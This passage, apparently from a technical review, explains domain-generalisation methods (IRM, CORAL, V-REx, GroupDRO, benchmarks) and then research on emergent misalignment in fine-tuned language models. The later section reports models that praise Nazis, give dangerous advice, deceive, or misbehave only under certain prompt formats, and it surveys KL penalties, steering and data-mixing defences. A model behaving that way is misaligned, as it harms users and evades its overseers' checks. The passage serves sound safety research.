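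Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied small ReLU networks. In some cases flatness guaranteed good generalisation, but in others the flattest networks could generalise badly. Algorithms designed to find flat minima still found networks that generalised well in some of those other cases, so something else about the algorithms must have helped. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that training with SAM or weight decay often led to sharper minima but could still improve generalisation.

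Ramé and colleagues propose that weight averaging works because it resembles averaging predictions. For squared error, the expected error of M averaged models is

bias² + (1/M) × variance + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over all possible training runs. Variance is how much one run's predictions differ from that average, and covariance is how much different runs' predictions deviate from it together. Averaging the networks' weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their outputs if the weights are close enough.

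In the price example, true demand at a price of 8 is 12%. If 20 networks make independent predictions scattered around 12% with a standard deviation of 10 points, their average will typically be off by about 2 points. If they scatter around 44% because they all continue the same wrong slope, the average will still be about 32 points too high.

If this explanation is right, averaging should help more with diversity shift, where training leaves the predictions undetermined, than with correlation shift, where the networks share a shortcut. As expected, weight averaging failed on Colored MNIST with the colours reversed. Ramé and colleagues also found that networks from a SAM run made more similar predictions, which may be why adding SAM didn't help. Consistent with the explanation, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that pairs of Mixout's random mixtures disagreed on 28% of images from the training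 domains and 43% from an unseen one. However, averaging the predictions of 100 such mixtures was about one percentage point less accurate in the unseen domain than using the single rescaled network, so resemblance to an ensemble may not be the whole explanation.

These image experiments measured accuracy and had no rule like the law of demand to check. If several demand models each obey that law, the average of their predictions obeys it too, but a network made by averaging their weights may not. Networks with non-negative weights are an exception, because averaging keeps the weights non-negative. If the original models break the law, averaging can cancel wrong slopes that vary from run to run but will preserve those the models share.

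## Penalties that ask for the same behaviour in every training domain

If data from several cities show that travellers respond to journey time in much the same way in all of them, travellers in the next city probably will too. If students take the tram in only one of the cities, the cause is probably where those students live. Ordinary training pools the records without tracking which city each came from, so it loses this information. Several methods keep the domain labels and penalise the network when it behaves differently across training domains.

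Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without data from the new domain, a designer has to assume that something stays the same there, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume stays the same. The assumption can also preserve a mistake that the training domains share. Models of school travel in both Kandy and Sahiwal had learned to associate a higher cost with continued use of a mode. A penalty on differences between the two cities would not remove this shared association, so it would not correct the predicted response to a fare increase.

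### The coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version of Colored MNIST that became the standard test. The network must decide whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time in every domain. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its label, but varied how often the colour matched the label from domain to domain.

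| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Across the two training domains, colour predicts the class correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so ERM relies more on colour. The odds that colour is right are 5.7 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for shape. When the two conflict, the best prediction from the pooled data is therefore the class indicated by colour, with 65% confidence. Even if the network uses both cues, its choice of class always follows colour, and in the test domain it is wrong nine times out of ten.

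The only clue in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its accuracy differs between the two domains. Colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, whereas shape does so 75% of the time in both. To succeed, a method must use this clue to favour shape over colour, even though doing so lowers training accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Matching the features

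One family of methods makes the network's internal features look alike in every domain. CORAL, which Sun and Saenko introduced in 2016, compares their averages and covariances. In the form used for several training domains, it minimises

average loss + λ × sum over pairs of domains of (|m₁ − m₂|² + |C₁ − C₂|²)

where m lists the average value of each feature in a domain and C lists how the features vary together. Each training step draws a batch of examples from every domain, computes m and C for each batch, and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

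Domain-adversarial training, the method behind the DANN networks described earlier, uses a classifier in place of a formula. Each step has three parts:

1. The network converts a batch from each domain into features.
2. A domain classifier adjusts its weights to get better at guessing which domain each example came from, and a label classifier does the same for the labels.
3. The feature weights move in the direction that lowers the label loss and raises the domain classifier's loss, with λ setting the balance.

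Neither method solves the coloured-digit problem. Half the digits are red in both training domains, so a feature that records only colour has the same average and spread in each, and a domain classifier given that feature can do no better than chance. The colour distributions differ only within a class, because colour matches the label for 90% of the digits in one domain and 80% in the other. A class-conditional version of domain-adversarial training compares the domains within each class.

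Matching feature distributions can also reduce accuracy when the proportions of labels differ between domains. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia in one hospital and 50% in another. If the features have identical distributions in both, the network must diagnose pneumonia in the same share of patients at each hospital. Its error rates at the two hospitals then add up to at least 40 percentage points, however good the X-rays are.

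### One best classifier for all domains

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) constrains the link between features and labels. The same classifier on those features must be the best possible one in every training domain. Shape meets this requirement because the best classifier has 75% confidence in both domains. Colour doesn't, because the best classifier for one domain is too confident for the other. IRM and feature matching can impose incompatible requirements on a network, and which requirement is reasonable depends on the causal structure, as Behnam and Wang stress.

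Finding the best classifier for every domain at every training step would be very slow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper test, in which one multiplies all the network's scores by a number s and checks whether the loss would improve. Training minimises the average over domains of

R(f) + λ × [slope of R(s × f) with respect to s, at s = 1]²

where R(f) is the loss in that domain. If the slope is zero in every domain, no domain would benefit from making the network more or less confident overall.

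A network that follows colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second, so the slopes are −0.087 and +0.087 and the average penalty is 0.0075. A network that follows shape with 75% confidence has zero penalty but a higher average loss (0.562 against 0.423), so its total is lower only if λ exceeds about 19. Networks that combine the two cues can have a lower total than either, so λ has to be considerably larger before colour loses its influence.

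Arjovsky and colleagues reported test accuracy of about 67% for IRM and 17% for ordinary training. The best possible score was 75%.

### Equal losses and worst losses

V-REx, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the losses themselves:

average loss + λ × variance of the loss across domains

On the coloured digits, the colour network's losses are 0.336 and 0.509, and the shape network's are both 0.562. In theory, V-REx should learn to use shape when λ is large. For any fixed network, the expected loss changes linearly with colour's reliability, so if the loss is equal at reliabilities of 90% and 80%, it is equal at every other reliability too, including 50%. At 50%, colour carries no information, and no network can do better than one that uses shape alone.

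V-REx is less suitable when one domain is simply harder. If the second domain contained more smudged digits, a network that handled every digit correctly would still have a higher loss there. V-REx would penalise the network for this difference in loss, but IRM would not.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO; Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) minimises the loss in the worst training domain. After every batch, it multiplies each domain's weight q by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, so domains with high losses count for more and more. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the network on the weighted loss.

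GroupDRO protects against a new domain that is a mixture of the training domains. The coloured digits' test domain isn't such a mixture, because colour matches the label 10% of the time there, compared with 90% and 80% in the training domains. The worst training domain is the second, where colour is still a better predictor than shape, at 80% accuracy compared with 75%. When the two cues conflict, GroupDRO's best network would give the class indicated by colour a probability of 57%, compared with 65% for ERM's, so both would choose the same class.

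### The number of domains needed

Two training domains are enough for the coloured digits because there is only one shortcut. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that the number of domains IRM needs can grow with the number of unstable features.

Suppose digits have a colour and a patterned background. In the first training domain, colour gives 2 units of evidence about the label and background gives 1. In the second, colour gives 1 and background gives 2. Their sum is 3 units in both domains. If the noise is also the same, a network that adds them satisfies IRM's condition and predicts better than one that uses shape alone. In a new domain where they give −1 and −2, the sum is strong evidence for the wrong label. A third training domain in which each gave 1 would rule out the sum and every other combination of the two. With 100 such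 features, a linear model could need more than 100 training domains, and few datasets have that many.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also studied nonlinear networks, which can behave properly near the training data but rely on shortcuts elsewhere. They found that IRM can fail badly unless the test data are similar enough to the training data, which removes much of the reason for using it.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (2021), by Yining Chen, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues, is a partial reply from a group that included two of the same researchers. It analyses a different procedure, which matches features in rounds and discards unstable ones each time. The paper proves that the number of domains this procedure needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of unstable features. The proof relies on a simple model of the data, so it shows that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but gives little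 evidence of how well the procedure would work on photographs or travel surveys.

### A zero penalty for the wrong network

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM's practical penalty, which is easier to compute than the original test, can miss the invariant solution even with unlimited data.

A small change to the coloured digits gives an example of the kind they studied. In it, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, the labels are −1 and +1, and the loss is squared error. The intended network outputs 0.8 with the sign indicated by the shape, whatever the colour. Another network outputs 0.96 with that sign when colour agrees with shape, and 0.29 when they conflict. Both networks have an IRM penalty of exactly zero.

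| Network | Output, cues agree | Output towards shape, cues conflict | Loss, colour 90% reliable | Loss, colour 80% | Loss, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Other network with zero penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| ERM | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

IRM would select the other network because it has the lower training loss, but that network is hardly better than ERM in the test domain. All three still classify with equal accuracy because shape is now the stronger cue. The harm is to the predicted probabilities, which a travel forecaster adds up.

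The penalty is zero because two errors cancel. In the first training domain, the output of 0.96 is slightly too weak and the output of 0.29 is too strong. Multiplying both by the same number would improve one and worsen the other by the same amount. The errors cancel at every level of colour reliability, so the penalty would stay at zero even with more training domains. With squared error, these false solutions appear only when shape predicts the label correctly more than about 85% of the time, so they don't arise with the original coloured digits.

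Calibration in every training domain is a stricter test, which the false solution fails. It requires each output to match the average label among the examples that receive it. In the table, examples with an output of 0.96 have an average label of 0.98 in one training domain and 0.95 in the other. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wald and colleagues that relates invariance to calibration in every domain.

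### DomainBed and the case for ordinary training

In the DomainBed comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM and eight specialised methods, including CORAL, DANN, IRM and GroupDRO, with the same network architectures. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Tuned ERM also beat the best published results, scoring 85.7% on PACS against 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home against 65.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because most earlier work on PACS had used an 18-layer network, while DomainBed used a 50-layer one and randomly cropped and recoloured the training images. But the specialised methods in DomainBed had the same advantages, and their penalties gave them no clear lead over ERM. This result changed many researchers' minds about the field.

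Defenders of IRM can reasonably answer that six of the seven datasets hardly test it. Only the coloured digits contain the reversal that IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that in the other six, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels.

The usual way of choosing λ, by validation accuracy, also works against IRM. On validation data from the coloured digits' training domains, the colour network would score 85% and the shape network 75%, so an analyst using these scores would reject every λ that worked. Holding out one training domain for validation doesn't help, since colour still predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time there. Choosing by accuracy in the test domain would find a good λ, but that would mean tuning on the target domain.

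Liu and colleagues prove that no selection rule can avoid this problem completely. If two versions of a network disagree about even one input, a new domain could consist of only that input, labelled so that the chosen version is wrong. Any useful rule therefore has to assume something about which domains are likely.

Their experiments also show how much a badly chosen penalty can lower accuracy. They trained networks with the default settings and with randomly drawn ones, where the weight of the V-REx penalty could be anything from 0.1 to 100,000. Averaged over these settings, V-REx scored 57.6% on Office-Home and 40.5% on TerraIncognita, while ERM scored 65.8% and 46.2%. A tuned V-REx would presumably do better. When they chose each run's stopping point by accuracy on a held-out training domain, V-REx did not improve, scoring 57.2% and 39.9%.

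### Where the invariance breaks down

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, investigated what caused the DomainBed result. They measured whether a simple classifier could tell domains apart from a network's features, first among the training domains and then with an unseen domain included. They also measured how well the best possible final layer could separate the classes in the unseen domain, which shows whether errors come from the features or the classifier.

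The study used its own version of the coloured digits, in which each domain has a random colour for each digit. Nearly every method, including ERM, produced features that looked the same in all the training domains, which is what the penalties are meant to achieve. But features from the unseen domain were still easy to tell apart from the rest, and the error there was usually above 80%. The network had presumably memorised which training colours went with which digit, which is enough to make the training domains look alike.

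The one exception was a penalty on any statistical dependence between the features and the domain. At the right strength, it made the unseen domain indistinguishable as well and cut the error to 9%. Stronger versions prevented the network from fitting the training data.

The failure on Camelyon17's tissue images was different. During training, features from different hospitals became harder to tell apart, even for hospitals outside the training data. But in those unseen hospitals the features also became less reliable for separating tumour from healthy tissue, and the size of this decline varied widely between random seeds. Greater invariance did not come with lower error, and Galstyan and colleagues could not establish whether it caused the decline or only coincided with it.

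Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, give a reason to expect such losses. A feature may be useful in only some domains. Distance to the nearest tram stop, for example, helps to predict travel in every city that has trams. If the features must be the same in every domain, one city without trams can force the network to discard it. They prove that adding domains can only tighten this requirement, so the features of a network that satisfies it exactly can't become more informative about the label as domains are added.

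To test this, they trained networks on rotated and coloured digits, keeping the total number of images fixed while increasing the number of domains. With a CORAL penalty of weight 1, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with the largest number of domains. With a weight of 500, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. They don't report ERM results for this test, so part of the decline may come from having fewer images per domain. The larger decline under the heavier penalty is better evidence for their argument.

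Rosenfeld and colleagues' result implies that a designer needs many training domains to expose shortcuts, but each added domain can also make the network lose a useful feature.

On real images, Nguyen and colleagues list CORAL below ERM on all four DomainBed datasets they use. The differences are small on PACS (83.5% against 83.8%) and Office-Home (66.0% against 66.6%) and larger on DomainNet (39.2% against 41.6%) and TerraIncognita (43.8% against 47.2%). Galstyan and colleagues note that the mix of labels in TerraIncognita differs sharply between domains, the condition under which feature matching does the most harm.

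### Larger comparisons in 2026

Researchers still publish new methods that they say outperform all earlier ones. *DSP-Reg*, which penalises weights whose influence on the output differs between domains, reports an average accuracy of 66.7% on image benchmarks, higher than all competing methods. Given DomainBed's results, such claims need independent testing.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* compares ERM with eight specialised methods for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It tunes them all by the same procedure, choosing settings by validation in the training domains. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers 95 transfer tasks and required training 7,402 networks. The eight methods don't include CORAL, IRM, V-REx or GroupDRO, but one of them, JAT, is a direct descendant of domain-adversarial training. The table gives average accuracy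 in the unseen domain, with a network trained on that domain as a ceiling.

| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Kitchen actions, new kitchen | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults, new speed | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

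The study calls the gains over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment, where the best method gains 1 point, and for the human, animal and cartoon actions, where a gain of 2 points is about as large as the variation between random seeds. But the gains are more than marginal in the kitchens, where the best method gains 5 points, nearly half the distance to the ceiling, and on the motors, where it gains 8 points and beats ERM at all four speeds. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates these gains somewhat, but probably not by that much.

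The study's other criticism, that no method is consistently best, is better supported. MBCD, the best method on the kitchen data, came last on the motor data, slightly below ERM. MOOSA was the most dependable, with a higher average than ERM on every task in the table. It trains the network on extra problems, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, but doesn't penalise differences between domains. JAT, which does penalise them, gained 3 points on the kitchen data and 1 point or less elsewhere.

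More varied training data helped more than any method. ERM's accuracy rose from 51.3% with one training kitchen to 59.8% with two, and from 42.6% with one motor speed to 69.9% with three. Some of that improvement must come from having more examples, since the benchmark didn't hold the total number of examples fixed. Whether the improvement came from variety or quantity may not matter much to someone deciding how to spend a budget.

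### What a stronger pretrained network changes

Nearly all of these networks start from weights learned on a large general collection of images or videos. Better starting weights, rather than the penalties, could explain much of the progress on unseen domains, and they may also reduce how much a penalty can help.

Galstyan and colleagues tested this on Camelyon17. An ordinary network trained from scratch misclassified 28.7% of images from the test hospital. When they instead froze the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and trained only the final layer, the error fell to 7.7%. The best final layer they could fit using the test hospital's labels had an error of 6.2%, so pretraining had removed most of the avoidable error. This comparison may overstate the benefit of pretraining, because the pretrained network also had a different architecture and the improvement at a second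 unseen hospital was much smaller, from 16.4% to 13.8%.

With those features frozen, the penalties made no useful difference. GroupDRO had an error of 7.8% and IRM 8.1%, while simply turning off weight decay gave 7.0%. However, freezing the features limits what IRM can do, because its purpose is to change which features the network uses.

Using a different pretrained network can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the dataset. In the results that Nguyen and colleagues list, replacing the usual 50-layer network with a pretrained vision transformer raised ERM's accuracy from 66.6% to 72.2% on Office-Home and from 41.6% to 47.3% on DomainNet, but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.0% on TerraIncognita. Each change is larger than the difference between CORAL and ERM on the same dataset.

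CLIP is a model that learned to match images from the web with their captions. In MMDG-Bench, it scored 91.1% on the actions by humans, animals and cartoons without any training on the task, which closes more than 90% of the gap between ERM and a network trained on the target. CLIP had probably seen plenty of cartoons already, so the domain was hardly new to it, though it was new to the benchmark's other networks. On the kitchen footage, which comes from cameras worn by the cooks, CLIP scored only 33.0%. The best general model tested reached 39.7%, far below ERM's 59.8%.

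The benchmark also includes a partial repeat of the comparison, using pretrained transformers for both video and sound. The best method's lead over ERM shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7 in the kitchens and from 2.0 to 1.5 on the human, animal and cartoon actions. MOOSA, which had been dependable in the earlier comparison, fell below ERM on both tasks. JAT led on the second task and tied with ERM on the first. In the kitchens, ERM scored lower with the transformers (56.0%) than without them (59.8%), so the results don't establish that stronger pretraining makes the methods redundant. They suggest instead that a method's advantage with one pretrained network is a poor guide to its advantage with another.

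A controlled test by Nguyen and colleagues on PACS found that the choice of penalty can still matter after pretraining. They started from a pretrained transformer and added six small subnetworks, called experts, with a router that sets how much each one contributes to a prediction. This network scored 89.1% without any alignment penalty. Forcing the features to match across all the training domains lowered the score to 87.1%, and matching randomly chosen pairs of domains lowered it to 87.0%. Their method matches features only between domains that use the same expert for the same class, and it reached 90.9% when combined with two penalties on the router. Without the router penalties, selective matching scored 89.0%, about the same as no matching, so the gain can't be credited to invariance alone.

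## Constraints on the fine-tuning of language models

Developers adapt a language model to a new job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a few thousand examples of that job. The examples cover one kind of prompt, such as coding requests, but the same weights produce the model's answers to every other kind. Fine-tuning can therefore change answers on subjects that are not in the examples, and the ordinary training loss does not prevent this. A useful constraint would preserve the model's behaviour on other prompts while letting it learn the job.

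### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

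*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that in the original study, Betley's team reported misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on another 48. The team had picked the eight because they produced interesting behaviour but had chosen the other 48 in advance, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

Two control datasets used similar coding requests. In one, the answers contained secure code, and in the other they contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so neither fine-tuning on code nor flawed code alone explains the effect.

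The effect also isn't specific to code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects produced it, while fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects did not.

Some models are much more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of their 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it with both random seeds. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight smaller open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relation between size and susceptibility. They excluded test prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, but it also lost nearly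 seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of that score may reflect lost competence.

The two newest models scored lowest, with 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. This is encouraging, but Gemma's score for deception alone was 0.425. Qwen's result may be due to the fine-tuning method, LoRA, which adjusted the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The comparisons of constraints below used older models, so they don't establish how much a constraint would add on the newest ones.

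### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, and found that one, which they call a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a fine-tuned model suppressed them. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens a feature the model already has, which is something like a shortcut because it fits thousands of bad answers at once.

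In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a general evil persona doesn't capture the pattern of emergent misalignment. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation somewhat stronger. When they instead told the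 original models to behave badly, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance.

These findings are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a persona feature more on prompts that resemble the training data. Format matters as well as subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote training examples in a different format but kept the content the same, for instance by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

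*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. But erosion can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice had just as strong an effect on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, since the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training set-ups.

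### A penalty on drift from the original model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, makes it costly for fine-tuning to change these probabilities. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives the formula, where P is the fine-tuned model's distribution and Q the original's:

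KL = sum over tokens of P(token) × log[P(token) / Q(token)]

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the average of this quantity.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives "no" 90% and "yes" 10%. If fine-tuning moves both to 50%, the divergence is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 10% and "no" otherwise, and fine-tuning adds a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the original model. Raising "yes" to 90% gives a divergence of 1.76 nats. If every training example answers "yes", training without the penalty pushes that probability towards 100%. With the penalty, it settles at 48% for λ = 1 and 22% for λ = 5. The penalty resists good and bad changes alike, because the calculation is the same whether "yes" is a harmful answer or a correct fact that the original model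 lacked.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this penalty and several alternatives in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They computed the divergence only on the fine-tuning data, which could have been a serious weakness because penalties on a network's slopes can fail away from the data used to compute them.

### What the constraints removed and what they cost

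In their main experiment, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on insecure code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked it eight general questions, each in three formats, and had another model score the answers. They also asked held-out questions on the fine-tuning subject. Bad answers to these count as success because they show that the model learned its narrow task. This tests whether a method can confine a change to one subject.

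The alternatives included a penalty on the squared distance between the old and new models' activations, and preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction, and removes it afterwards. Two others mixed ordinary instructions and answers into the training data, in an amount equal to 5% of it. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

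| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Bad answers, fine-tuned subject | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

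The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misalignment on prompts unlike those used to enforce it, presumably because it limited the overall change in the weights, which the model uses for all prompts. It also nearly halved how much the model learned of its narrow task.

How much the KL penalty hurt performance on harmless tasks depended on how far the task departed from what the model already did. In one test, the model had to simplify algebra in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on the three harder versions, while the KL penalty left the model at 0% or 1%, where it had started. But on questions about texts in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, the penalty did not lower the score (44.6% with it, 41.6% without). The Faroese task is closer to what a customer might want, though both results come from single runs.

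Preventive steering did well on both of these tasks but badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With a KL penalty, accuracy rose to 88%. Preventive steering left accuracy at 66% at low strength and lowered it to 38% at high strength.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), which studies traits that models acquire when they train on another model's outputs, shows how the cost of a KL penalty grows with its strength:

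| Training | Misaligned answers | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 29.6% | – |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 26.3% | −0.7 points |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 20.1% | −3.5 points |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 | 9.9% | −8.8 points |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 3.6% | −12.3 points |
| Penalty on drift in one direction | 6.5% | 0.0 points |

The method in the last row penalises movement along a single internal direction associated with the trait, but only when that movement goes outside a tolerated range. Its misalignment rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, but it avoided the loss of accuracy that the KL penalty caused at similar levels of misalignment.

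Stopping training early also limits drift. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at regular intervals and looked for the last version with no significant misalignment. Those versions had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of seven cases. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same misalignment test to choose the stopping point and to judge the result. The chosen versions might show more misalignment on new questions.

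Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, in most of their experiments, misalignment kept growing as the training loss fell. They also tried several step-size schedules while fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, and none gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. Early stopping may therefore sacrifice more performance on some tasks than it did on insecure code.

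### Mixing in ordinary data

In Kaczér and colleagues' table, only mixing in ordinary data removed most of the general misalignment without weakening performance on the narrow task. Their selection method gives priority to examples that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent on general questions, so the researchers filtered them out. The misaligned models used for selection had been trained on other subjects, so the method can be used without knowing the harmful data in advance.

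However, the general questions are an easier test of data mixing than of the KL penalty, because the added data are general requests fairly similar to the test questions. Prompts that resemble the harmful data would be a harder test.

Dubiński and colleagues ran such a test with GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary conversation. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions in a format similar to the coding data.

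| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, coding-like format | GPT-4.1, coding-like format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The ordinary examples had apparently taught the models to behave well only on some prompts, which they distinguished by format. Behaviour also came to depend on the prompt when the mixed examples were similar to each other. After training on recipes that were harmful only when they contained seafood, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but gave some to versions that mentioned fishing or the sea.

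One of the original controls also had this problem. GPT-4.1 models were trained on flawed code that users had requested for teaching, and they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a similar classroom framing.

Benign data seem to suppress misalignment better when used after the harmful data than alongside them. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress misalignment on their test questions after training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, after which GPT-4o's misalignment rate was about 0.4% even in the coding-like format. Such repairs may be slower than they appear, though. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but attributes most of this to differences in answer length. When lengths were matched, further training could make the models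 misaligned again.

### Removing directions from the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, stops training from using particular internal concepts. Researchers first identify directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove each direction d, scaled to length 1, from the activations h:

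h ← h − (h · d) d

One way to constrain fine-tuning is to remove the component of an activation h along a chosen direction d, so that the model must learn using the remaining directions. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Schreiber and Goldstein report that this reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models tested and balanced safety and task performance better than early stopping did. However, the method requires a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret the features.

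Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, replace the removal with a soft constraint and choose the features automatically. They look for features that produce misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in a misaligned one. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is its activation in the model under training and z₀ its activation in the original. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign reverses. Like the slope penalty on fares, this costs nothing unless the model moves in the wrong direction.

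The researchers chose 20 features using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on bad financial advice. They applied the penalty while fine-tuning on six subjects, including health, law and insecure code. Misalignment on separate general prompts fell by 93% on average, performance on the narrow task fell by 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. At similar task performance, the method reduced misalignment more than a KL penalty or preventive steering.

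The constraint therefore carried over to new prompts and, with the features held fixed, to new fine-tuning subjects. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained beyond one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. They found other features in the same layer that could also produce it, and blocking those as well kept the rate of misalignment lower. Evidently, misalignment can still arise through features outside the fixed set being constrained, much as other terms in the Singapore travel model outweighed its fixed coefficient for walking time.

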